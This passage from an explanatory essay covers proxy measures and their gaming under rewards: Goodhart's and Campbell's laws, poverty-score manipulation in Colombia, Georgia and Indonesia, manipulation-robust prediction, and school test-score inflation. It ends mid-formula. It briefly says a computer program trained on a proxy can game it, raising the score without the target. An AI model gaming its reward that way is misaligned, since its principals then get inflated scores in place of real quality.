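# Proxy measures for unobservable targets, and how they are gamed when rewards depend on them

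## Unobservable targets, the proxies that stand in for them, and why rewards attach to proxies

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record in place of one they care about but cannot observe. Exam results stand in for learning, a household's possessions for its wealth, a list of diagnoses for how ill a patient is, and human ratings for the quality of an AI system's answers. A proxy can remain useful for decades while nobody gains from a high reading. Once pay, funding or the further training of a computer program depends on it, someone has a reason to raise the proxy itself, and it may no longer track its target. Economists call this Goodhart's law and researchers who evaluate social programmes call it Campbell's law, after two statements from the mid-1970s.

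The target is the quantity that somebody wants. The principal is whoever wants it and sets the reward, such as a ministry, an insurer or a company training a model. The optimiser is the person, organisation or program that changes its behaviour to raise the proxy. The term also covers a process that only selects high proxy values, as an admissions office does.

### Latent and manifest variables

In a driving test, the examiner infers a candidate's skill from what the candidate does, such as checking a mirror, stalling at a junction or reversing neatly into a space. Skill is a latent variable, which cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from other variables. The entries on the examiner's sheet are manifest variables, or indicators, which the examiner observes and records directly. The total score is the proxy on which the licence depends.

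The simplest measurement model for such a score is one line:

proxy = target + error

The error (in full, measurement error) is everything in the score that does not come from skill: quiet roads that morning, a lenient examiner, a bad night's sleep. In the usual version the error averages zero and has no relation to the target, so that good drivers are no luckier than bad ones. The variances then add up:

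variance of proxy = variance of target + variance of error

Reliability is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the target. If skill and luck vary by the same amount, reliability is one half. The correlation between proxy and target is the square root of reliability, or 0.71 here. Reliability also gives the best guess of a candidate's skill. Someone who scores two points above average probably has skill only one point above average, because on average half of that two-point margin is good luck.

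The standard way to estimate reliability without observing the target is to test the same people twice. If luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, the two scores have only the skill in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. Averaging four such tests would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the correlation with skill from 0.71 to 0.89. But repetition only reduces errors that differ from one test to the next. If every examiner uses the same easy route, a candidate who knows that route does well every time, so the score is very reliable but partly measures knowledge of the route.

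Psychologists use richer versions of the same idea. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) describes a latent variable model as an ordinary regression whose explanatory variable is unobserved. Each indicator rises with the latent variable at its own rate, called its loading. Researchers can't test this with one indicator, but they can with several, because the latent variable should account for everything the indicators have in common. Among people with exactly the same driving skill, for example, neat parking should no longer predict good mirror-checking. This condition is called local independence.

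### Why a target goes unobserved, and what a reward needs

Targets escape observation for different reasons, and the reason matters for what a principal can do about it.

Some targets, such as ability, are theoretical quantities. An example from economics is the real rate of interest, which is the ordinary rate minus the inflation that people expect. In the Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its Governor, he called the real rate "an abstract construct" because expectations differ from person to person and nobody can observe them. No amount of spending would make such a quantity directly observable, so it has to be estimated with a model.

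A counterfactual is unobservable in another way. An insurer may want to know what a patient would have cost under a rival's plan last year, but the patient was in only one plan. Randomly assigning patients to plans can show the average difference in cost between the two groups, but not what any one patient would have cost under the other plan.

Other targets can be observed only when it is too late to inform decisions. A school may want its pupils to do well at age forty. Central banks want low inflation, but inflation responds to policy only after a delay, so in the 1970s many of them used the growth of the money supply as a guide in the meantime. The last group of targets costs too much to measure. An interviewer could record everything a family eats and buys for a month, but hardly for every family in a country. These two groups are the easiest to deal with, because a principal can wait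 and check the target, or pay to measure it on a small sample.

A reward requires a measurement of each person or attempt that is available when the reward is due and can settle a dispute. Suppose a driving school earns a bonus for every pupil whose skill improves. The school claims that they all improved, and the authority doubts it. Without a record, they can't resolve the dispute, and either side can cheat the other. An auditor or a court can only enforce a rule about things that somebody recorded and a third party can check. Whoever pays the bonus could ask a trusted expert to judge the skill instead, and often should, but the expert's rating then becomes a proxy too, because it is a recorded quantity that the bonus depends on. A program that learns by trial and error likewise can't be trained without a number for every attempt. The remaining option is to pay a flat wage with no reward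 attached, which protects the measure from gaming but gives up the incentive.

### What happens when someone moves the proxy directly

A correlation of 0.71 can arise in several ways, and they behave very differently once somebody reaches in and changes the proxy.

A thermometer reading is an effect of the temperature in the room. Turning up the radiator raises both, but holding a lighter under the bulb raises the reading without warming the room. Most tests of ability have the same structure, because the ability being tested produces the answers. People can therefore earn the reward honestly by raising the target, which also raises the proxy. They can also raise only the proxy, which may take less effort.

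Other proxies are causes of their target. The number of children a clinic vaccinates helps determine how many people in the town are immune, so a clinic that works to raise that number does some good. But the same number of vaccinations would provide less protection if the clinic vaccinated children who were already immune or let the vaccine get warm. The principal also pays based on the written record of an injection, which is only an effect of the injection, so someone can record an injection that never took place.

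Other proxies share a cause with the target. Smoking stains fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers predict lung cancer quite well, but scrubbing them has no effect on the lungs. This is the worst structure for a reward because curing the cancer also leaves the stains in place, so someone who improves the target without changing the shared cause gets no credit.

Records of past proxies and targets are usually not enough to distinguish these structures, because all of them can produce the same correlation. A validation study that finds a strong correlation among people with no stake in the score therefore shows only how the proxy and target vary together when nobody is trying to change either.

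### Is there anything behind the indicators?

People dispute whether many targets exist independently of how they are measured, as the temperature of a room does. The discussion so far assumes that they do.

Borsboom and colleagues describe three positions on what a latent variable is. Realists hold that it exists whether or not anyone measures it, constructivists that the human mind constructs it, and operationalists that it is only a weighted sum of the answers. They argue that only realism fits the way psychologists use latent variable models, and their best argument concerns measurement error. If John outscores Jane on an intelligence test, the theory still assigns a probability to Jane being the more intelligent of the two. But the test can only have ranked them wrongly if there is a true ranking, so under operationalism the "error" in the measurement model has nothing to refer to. Operationalism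 also implies that every set of questions defines its own variable, so two different driving tests could never measure the same skill.

The argument concerns what a user of the model has to assume, not whether the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the outcomes as answers to test questions. The results fit a standard model of ability perfectly even though there was no coin-tossing ability to measure, so good statistical fit does not show that the target exists.

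They also distinguish two ways of connecting indicators to a latent variable. In a reflective model, the attribute produces the indicators. For example, dominance makes people more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the indicators determine the attribute. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood. A person's status rises because they got a pay rise, not the other way round. The formative model does not require status to exist apart from its indicators.

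This difference matters when rewards depend on the proxy. With a reflective target, whether the proxy matches the target is an empirical question. A driving-test candidate who memorises the test route scores higher without becoming more skilled, and a second test on unfamiliar roads can expose this. With a formative target, raising an ingredient raises the target by definition, so there is no hidden quantity for the score to misstate. A principal who dislikes the result has to argue that the index was a poor choice for some further purpose, such as predicting health.

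In an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors earned fees based on pupils' gains on a test, and turned out to be teaching the answers to particular questions. They gave an operationalist defence, arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test and that they had delivered it. Most observers were scandalised, which suggests that, at least when public money was at stake, they were realists who saw learning as something distinct from the score.

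The philosophical status of latent variables is still unsettled. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity in realist terms, so that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Bollen, reviewing definitions from across the social sciences, wrote that hardly anyone had analysed the status of latent variables in a general way. The blog post *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) objects to an article in which the personality psychologist Revelle compared latent variables to the Easter bunny, and attributes a "latent variable phobia" to the profession.

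A reward works by changing individuals, but the correlation used to justify a proxy usually comes from comparing them. Suppose that 70 per cent of people at John's level of intelligence get a certain question right. John himself might get it right seven times in ten, or seven in ten such people might always get it right and the rest never. Data from one sitting cannot distinguish these possibilities. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that standard models explain differences between people but almost nothing about what goes on inside one person. The philosopher Weinberger disputed this, arguing that a latent variable that is a cause at all must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions that users of such models make. Whoever is right, separate evidence is needed to show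 that a correlation found between people also holds within individuals.

### Selection without gaming

A proxy misleads predictably even if nobody reacts to the reward. Selection means choosing those with the highest proxy values while everyone's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose that in the driving test, skill and luck are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of 1.41 points and a correlation of 0.71 with skill. If the authority gives a prize to the top tenth by score, the winners' scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their average skill is that figure multiplied by the correlation, 0.71 × 1.75 = 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the authority could see skill and reward the top tenth on that, the winners' average skill would be 1.75 standard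 deviations above the mean. Under the score-based prize, 47 per cent of the winners are in the top tenth of drivers by skill.

Harsher selection widens the gap:

| Share chosen by score | Average score (standard deviations) | Average skill (standard deviations) | Correlation of score and skill among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
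| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.30 |

The values in the last column fall because the winners' scores are all high, and therefore close together, while their skills still differ a good deal. When two drivers have nearly the same score, the more skilful one must have had worse luck. Across all candidates the correlation between score and skill is still 0.71, but someone who looked only at prizewinners would find that the score barely predicts skill and might conclude that the test is poor.

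The third column shows that average skill keeps rising as the cut gets harsher, so selecting on this proxy still helps, though less than the scores suggest. This result depends on the normal distribution and may not hold if the errors have heavier tails, which make extreme luck more common.

A drop between a rewarded measure and a later check is weak evidence of misconduct until investigators have worked out how large a drop selection alone would produce. The top tenth scored 2.48 raw points above the mean, half from skill and half from luck. When they are tested again, their luck averages zero, so their lead falls by half to 1.24 points even if nobody has cheated.

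### Gaming as a further step

Gaming is a change in the optimiser's behaviour that raises the proxy but raises the target less than their earlier relation implied, or not at all. In the example, a candidate who scored one point higher used to have, on average, half a point more skill. Lessons that add a point of skill, and therefore a point of score, are not gaming. Memorising the route is gaming, because it adds a point of score but perhaps only a tenth of a point of skill. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both an instructor who sincerely believes that drilling the route is good teaching and a computer program that may have no beliefs about the matter.

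The measurement model now has an extra term:

proxy = target + error + gaming

The effect of the extra term depends on who games and how much. If all candidates add exactly one point, the same people win and the correlation remains 0.71. But the average score rises by one point, so an authority that publishes average scores every year will report an improvement in driving that did not happen. If candidates instead add different amounts, unrelated to their skill and with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the average skill of the top tenth falls from 1.24 to 1.01. The results are worse if weak drivers game the most, as they may well do because they have the most to gain. If the amount added falls by half a point for each extra point of skill, the correlation is 0.45 and the average skill of the top tenth is 0.78.

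So selection favors candidates who were already lucky but leaves the relation between proxy and target unchanged in the population, whereas gaming changes that relation. Detecting the change requires an audit measure, a second measure of the same target that carries no reward. If all candidates add a point to their official scores by learning the route, the top tenth average 3.48 points on the official test and 1.24 on unfamiliar roads. Selection explains 1.24 points of that 2.24-point gap, and gaming explains the remaining 1. Auditing all candidates, or a random sample, isolates gaming more clearly, because luck averages out in a group not chosen by score and the whole gap in averages is due to gaming.

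### Goodhart's and Campbell's statements

The best-known statement of the problem came out of a failure at the Bank of England. In September 1971 the Bank abandoned ceilings on bank lending and began to watch the growth of the money supply more closely, intending to control it through interest rates. Its economists had fitted equations that used incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms would hold. In 1972 one of them thought the equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), tested equations of this type, fitted to data from before the reform, on the ten quarters that followed. The equation for M3, the broad total that includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was statistically significant.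 The equation for companies' holdings was off by more than 11 per cent in one quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, the narrow total, did much better, with only two significant errors. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, called the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

Hacche's main explanation was that the reform had changed how banks behaved. The large banks, now free to compete, began to bid for big deposits at market rates and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. In his 1978 lecture, the Governor added that companies found it profitable to borrow from their banks and lend the money on in the wholesale markets, which swelled M3 but probably had much less effect on the real economy. Over two years, M3 grew by about 26 per cent a year and M1 by about 10. Goodhart and Crockett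 had already pointed out in *The importance of money* (1970) that the boundary of "money" had never been sharp.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had noticed that in most countries the relationship broke down worst for whichever money total the central bank had picked as its target. Selection would produce some of this, because central banks tended to pick the total with the steadiest past record, and the best of several records usually owes something to luck. Luck can explain why the chosen total later disappointed, but not why it did worse than the others. The British episode is also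 not a clean case of gaming, since nobody paid the banks to raise M3 and Britain had no public monetary target until 1976. The banks were responding to new rules, and the regularity broke as a side effect. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is a much stronger claim than Goodhart's "tend to".

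Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, approached the problem through rewards and careers. In 1976 he proposed some "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. Campbell went further than Goodhart's remark by claiming that the activity itself gets worse along with the number. His clearest example was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by failing to record complaints, which distorts only the statistic. They could also undermine justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell thought school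 achievement tests were open to both kinds of damage.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes includes something like a control group. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. If he was right, people trusted the census because little depended on it, and that trust would start to decline as soon as the figures were used for such decisions.

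## Poverty scores built from household assets

A government that wants to give money to its poorest households first has to find them. Rich countries can look up incomes in tax records. Where most people farm or work informally, few households pay tax, so the government has no record of what most of them earn and anybody can claim to be poor. The usual solution is a proxy means test, which predicts a household's income or spending from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the floor, the roof and whether there is a refrigerator. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) lists Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines among the countries that use one. Kenya uses the same idea to set what people pay for public health insurance, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer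 Health Costs* (2026). Its system predicts their income from dozens of questions about how they live and what they own.

### From a survey to a score

The test starts with a sample. Interviewers visit several thousand households and record in detail what each one spends, what it owns and who lives there. Statisticians then run a regression, which finds the weights that make the possessions predict spending as closely as possible. With invented numbers, the result might be:

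predicted log spending = 4.00 + 0.25 (refrigerator) + 0.30 (motorcycle) − 0.20 (earth floor) − 0.10 × number of children

The formula uses the logarithm of spending because households that own a refrigerator tend to spend a certain percentage more, not a fixed number of dollars more.

Next, the government sends interviewers door to door with only the short list of questions. In Indonesia, this census covers 25 million households and takes place every three or four years. Under the invented formula, a family with a refrigerator, a motorcycle, an earth floor and three children scores 4.05, or about $57 per person a month. If the cut-off is $50, the family gets nothing. Without the refrigerator, it would score 3.80, or about $45, and would qualify. A single answer can therefore decide whether a family receives benefits for several years.

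Even when households answer honestly, their scores can be far off, because households with the same possessions spend different amounts. Suppose the regression explains half the variation in log spending, so the correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.71, as in the driving test, and both follow a normal distribution. If the programme pays the fifth of households with the lowest scores, it reaches 57 per cent of the poorest fifth. The 43 per cent it misses are errors of exclusion. Because the number of places is fixed, the programme pays an equal number of households that are not in the poorest fifth, and these are errors of inclusion.

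The programme misses more poor households when the cut-off is a fixed amount of money. A regression predicts the same average spending for all households with the same possessions, so predictions vary less than actual spending and the very poor look better off than they are. If a fifth of households live below the poverty line, only 12 per cent have predicted spending below it, and the programme misses 61 per cent of the poor. These figures all assume that the regression explains half the variation in spending, and a better regression would reduce the errors. But errors occur even when every household reports its possessions truthfully, so an inspector who finds a comfortable family on the list can't conclude that anybody lied.

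### Colombia before and after officials had the formula

Colombia built its system, SISBEN (Spanish for System of Beneficiary Selection), in the early 1990s. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, which ran from 0 for the poorest to 100. Municipalities chose when to hold the interviews, carried them out and processed the answers. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other benefits. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

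The score distinguished the rich from the poor much better than it distinguished among the poor. In a national survey from 1993, people with scores from 0 to 25 had an average income of 0.11 times the minimum wage, and those with scores from 25 to 50 had an average of 0.15 times. The average rose to 0.60 times for scores from 50 to 75 and 2.08 times for scores above 75.

At first, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, so local politicians had a reason to offer interviews to please voters. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before the one in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. The scores could still be accurate even if the interviews were timed to win votes.

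Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it. The estimated drop in the distribution of scores at 47 never exceeded 0.08 in the four years up to 1997 and was never statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001.

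Such an excess on the rewarded side of a threshold is called bunching, and the standard way to detect it is a density test. Living conditions vary gradually across a population, so honest scoring should put roughly as many families at 48 as at 47, whatever the shape of the distribution. The test counts the families in narrow bands of the score, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cut-off, and extends both curves to the cut-off. If their heights there differ by more than chance would explain, something has probably moved families across. The test doesn't require knowing any family's true score. The same reasoning applies to the spike in ambulance response times in England.

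A density test doesn't show what caused the gap, so Camacho and Conover checked explanations other than manipulation. The formula might have produced more scores just below 47 than just above, but they found no break there when they worked through its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but a recession would lower scores across the whole distribution without cutting it off at one number. Their most useful evidence came from an audit measure, the SISBEN formula applied to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 that had no bearing on benefits. The distribution was smooth at 47 in all three years. Judging by these surveys, Colombians were getting better off over the decade, while the most common SISBEN score fell.

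The records also suggest that people who cheated usually falsified the answers rather than the score itself, because in most cases the recorded answers did produce the recorded score. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. Families copying from their neighbours would not easily explain the records of one municipality, where some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were supposedly interviewed on a single day. Their records all had a score of 31, identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

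The 45,000 also illustrate a weakness of the density test. It compares the counts close to the cut-off on either side, so a clerk who moves everybody from 60 to 31 doesn't affect the result at 47. The test mostly detects cheating that moves scores just far enough to cross the cut-off.

If politicians were behind the changes, there should be more changes where each vote mattered more. Camacho and Conover measured competition by how close the previous mayoral election was. When competition was one standard deviation higher, the break at 47 was about 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. In two comparison periods further from the election, competition made no detectable difference. This fits the political explanation, but the main estimate comes from only 132 observations and the comparisons from more than 450, so the samples differ in more than timing.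 Colombian mayors also could not stand for immediate re-election, so their motive would have to be their party's success or a later office.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. They put the cost at about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. How much harm this did depends on who the three million were. Camacho and Conover found evidence that officials lowered scores, but not that they raised them, so helping some people did not disqualify others. Some of those helped may have been poor families whom the formula had wrongly excluded, in which case the false answers corrected an error. If political connections decided who got help, as Camacho and Conover suspect, much of the money went to people who needed it less.

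### Georgia and the second interview

In Georgia, households themselves caused the bunching. Since 2015, the country's Targeted Social Assistance programme has used a proxy means test that reduces benefits in steps as a household's score rises, with a large drop at 65,000. The agency recalculates a family's score after events such as a birth, a death or the purchase of a car. A family that thinks its score is wrong can also ask for a new interview after a year.

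McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared families' first scores with their latest ones. A density test found no significant break at 65,000 in the first scores (p = 0.125, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight). The latest scores showed an obvious excess of families just below the cut-off (p = 0.001). The agency had recorded the reason for each new interview, which showed who had asked for it. About 10 per cent of families just below 65,000 requested one, compared with about 30 per cent just above. The rate of interviews initiated by the agency did not jump at the cut-off. This evidence is more direct than Colombia's because it identifies the step at which families reacted to the cut-off.

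A family can request a new interview without intending to lie, although McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat such requests as attempts at manipulation. Scores depend partly on luck, such as what the interviewer notices, so a family just above the cut-off of 65,000 might qualify on a second try, while a family just below it has no reason to ask for one. Part of the break in the density of scores would therefore appear even if everyone answered truthfully, because families leave the band just above the cut-off faster than the band just below it. The density test can't distinguish this effect from families hiding assets.

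The families who responded to the cut-off were also poorer than others with similar scores. They were about 20 per cent less likely to be in the top third by earned income. Gaming a poverty programme does less damage when the neediest do most of it, unlike in the driving test, where gaming by the weakest drivers did the most damage. The neediest are the ones who should qualify, so their gaming may correct some errors of exclusion.

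### Indonesia's hidden televisions

A family that wants to appear poorer in a survey can hide its television or go without one, but only going without changes how it lives. When England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth, people boarded them up. If poverty scores had the same effect, families might go without useful things such as livestock or a decent toilet.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with an experiment in Indonesia's 2015 targeting census. The questionnaire included a new question about flat-screen televisions in a randomly chosen half of the country's 34 provinces, and one about the number of rooms in the other half. A second random draw decided whether households in each province were also asked about active SIM cards or about their toilet. The government did not use any of the new questions in its formula, but households had no way to know this. Most questions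 stay the same from one census to the next, so a family could reasonably expect a television to count against it in future.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households, in every province, about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting a flat-screen set was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only about 11 per cent of households reported one, so this was a fall of 15 per cent. The other three questions had no detectable effect. By March 2017 the gap for televisions had narrowed to 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

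Television sales did not fall. Banerjee and colleagues used monthly figures from a market research firm covering retailers that account for 85 to 90 per cent of large flat-screen sales. A 15 per cent drop in ownership over six months would have required sales to fall by 61 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. They concluded that at least 96 per cent of the decline was a change in reporting rather than in ownership. Phone companies' records also showed no detectable change in SIM cards, although those estimates were much less precise.

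The likely reason is that a family loses much less by hiding an asset than by not buying it. It can cover its television when the interviewer arrives and still have it afterwards, whereas not buying one means giving up years of use for an uncertain gain at a census up to four years away. Families also don't know the formula, which covers 34 characteristics of the home and its contents. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that Indonesia's test would amount to a tax of about 15 per cent on consumption if households fully understood it. That is enough to change what people buy, but few households can have understood the test that well.

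Differences in how easy each item was to hide, and how much hiding it helped, may also explain why households underreported only televisions. When Banerjee and colleagues re-estimated the government's formula with the new items included, denying a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for lying about one of the other items. Interviewers usually walk through the house, so rooms and toilets are hard to conceal. SIM cards are easy to conceal but so common, at more than two per household, that owning one hardly suggests wealth. Banerjee and colleagues present these explanations as speculation.

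The result is reassuring about whether households change what they buy, but less reassuring about audits. The follow-up survey played no part in deciding benefits, and the agencies that decided them could not see identifiable answers from it. People still seem to have hidden their televisions. An audit measure is reliable only if respondents believe that their answers will not affect them, and the government also calculates poverty rates from this survey. The sales figures were a better check because they came from shops rather than households.

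The experiment also measured only the effect of adding one question to a long list. Households in every province were already asked about refrigerators and motorcycles, so comparing provinces would not reveal whether those questions had discouraged people from buying these goods over the previous decade. Simpler rules might distort behavior more. The charity GiveDirectly used to choose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof, and a family that knows this has a clear reason to keep the thatch.

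### Secrecy, and weights that allow for faking

Governments mostly respond by keeping the formula secret. In Indonesia only a few officials know it. Colombia introduced a second version of SISBEN in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder to cheat just enough to qualify, but people can guess that owning a television counts against them without knowing the exact weights. Camacho and Conover cite work by Bottia and colleagues that found people manipulated the second version too. Secrecy also prevents rejected families from checking whether the government applied the formula correctly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that secrecy conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people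 to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

Their alternative is to publish the formula but choose weights that allow for how people will respond to them. Suppose a rule pays an amount *b* for each unit of some behaviour, and that changing the behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², so each further unit costs more to fake than the last. The person stops when the next unit costs as much as it earns, at *d* = *b*/*c*. An ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit how people behave when nothing is at stake, whereas a manipulation-robust regression picks weights to fit their behaviour after they have added *b*/*c*, so it relies less on behaviours that are easy to fake. As with the driving-test candidates, faking makes the ranking less accurate only if some people do more of it than others, so the method also estimates how much the cost varies between people.

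Björkegren and colleagues tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, in an experiment designed to resemble poverty targeting and digital lending. An app recorded how participants used their phones. In some weeks it paid them for a single behaviour, such as a few shillings per evening text, which showed how easily they could change it. In other weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the exact formula and could try out different behaviours using sliders.

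The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the study's latest estimates of *c*: 0.035 cents for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. The robust rules used these differences. In one pair of rules, the weight on texts sent fell from 0.50 to 0.10, while in another the weight on outgoing calls fell only from 0.66 to 0.53.

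Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that publishing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23 per cent and that of the robust rules by 9.3 per cent. Robust weights thus removed 59 per cent of the loss from publication, but the standard error was 18.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent. The robust method is slightly less accurate if nobody games the rule. For income, the model in the appendix predicted a typical error of $3.57 for the standard rule and $3.58 for the robust one when both were secret, and $3.88 and $3.59 when both were public. For intelligence, the robust rule made almost no difference.

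The experiment used phone behaviour and weekly payments, not houses and years of benefits, and people with more at stake and more time would probably find easier ways to fake. A government would also have to estimate how hard each item on its questionnaire is to fake, though it might not need an experiment to do so. When Björkegren and colleagues replaced their experimental estimates of this difficulty with ones from hypothetical survey questions, the predicted error for income with a public formula was $3.64, still well below the standard rule's.

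The robust approach would favour assets that an interviewer can check, such as rooms and toilets, over televisions. That would help against families who hide possessions, but it would have done little in the Colombian municipality with 45,000 identical scores, because someone falsifying records in an office can change the number of rooms as easily as the number of televisions.

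## School test scores

A teacher can raise a class's test scores by teaching what the test covers and skipping the rest. This doesn't require falsifying anything, unlike changing a family's poverty score in Colombia, where somebody had to record a false answer. The damage depends on how much of the subject the test leaves out, and most tests leave out nearly all of it.

### A small sample of a large subject

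A test is a small sample of questions from a large domain, such as fifth-grade mathematics, and the score is supposed to represent the whole domain. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) gives the example of a vocabulary test. Very rare words would be useless because everybody would score close to zero, and very common words would be useless because everybody would score close to 100 per cent. The tester therefore picks words that some people know and others don't. These words matter only because someone who knows many of them probably also knows many of the words left out of the test.

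Suppose a test is meant to measure how many of 10,000 words a pupil knows, and she knows 6,000. If the test uses 40 of those words drawn at random, she will get about 24 right, give or take three. If her teacher obtains the list in advance and drills it, she will get all 40. Her score will have risen from about 60 to 100 per cent, but she will have learned only about 16 words.

Something similar can happen without a leak if the test is predictable. Suppose that every year's 40 words come from the same 1,000, of which the pupil knows 600, and that her teacher has time to teach 400 new words. If the teacher picks them from the whole domain, the pupil's score and her vocabulary both rise to about 64 per cent. If the teacher picks them from the 1,000, her vocabulary still rises to 64 per cent, but her score rises to 100. The score then overstates her vocabulary by 36 percentage points, which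 researchers call score inflation.

Campbell made the same distinction in 1976. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. In the vocabulary example, normal teaching means teaching words drawn from the whole domain.

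*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), the most recent survey of the field, lists several ways in which schools respond to pressure on scores. Reallocation means moving time towards tested material. Coaching means teaching features of a particular test, such as how to eliminate wrong multiple-choice options. Schools may also practise triage, concentrating on pupils near a pass mark, or they may cheat. Reallocation can also happen between subjects or goals. Koretz (2008) points out in *A Measured Approach* that achievement tests cover only some subjects and don't measure curiosity, motivation or the ability to work in a group.

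### How a bonus redirects a teacher's hours

A simple example shows how a test can be an excellent proxy until somebody pays for the score. A teacher has up to 10 hours a week, to divide between teaching for understanding (*u*) and drill (*d*). Both help pupils learn, but understanding helps more, while drill does more for the score:

learning = 2*u* + *d*

score = *u* + 2*d*

At first nothing depends on the score. All teachers divide their time evenly, though some work longer than others.

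| Teacher's week | Learning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, split evenly | 9 | 9 |
| 10 hours, split evenly | 15 | 15 |
| 6 hours, all drill | 6 | 12 |
| 10 hours, all drill | 10 | 20 |

Among the teachers who split their time evenly, score and learning are always equal and so perfectly correlated. If the school then pays teachers for each point of the score, each hour moved from understanding to drill earns one more point, so the 10-hour teacher spends all 10 hours on drill. The score rises from 15 to 20, and learning falls from 15 to 10. The earlier correlation showed only that teachers who worked longer had higher scores and more learning. Because those teachers all split their time evenly, it couldn't show how a different split would affect either one.

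A correlation calculated after the change would not reveal the problem either. If all teachers switch to drill but still work different hours, the score is always twice the learning, so the correlation is perfect again. Only a separate measure of learning would show that average learning had fallen.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how large a bonus should be in such cases. In their version, a teacher puts effort into basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher gets a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point. The best value of α is:

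α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

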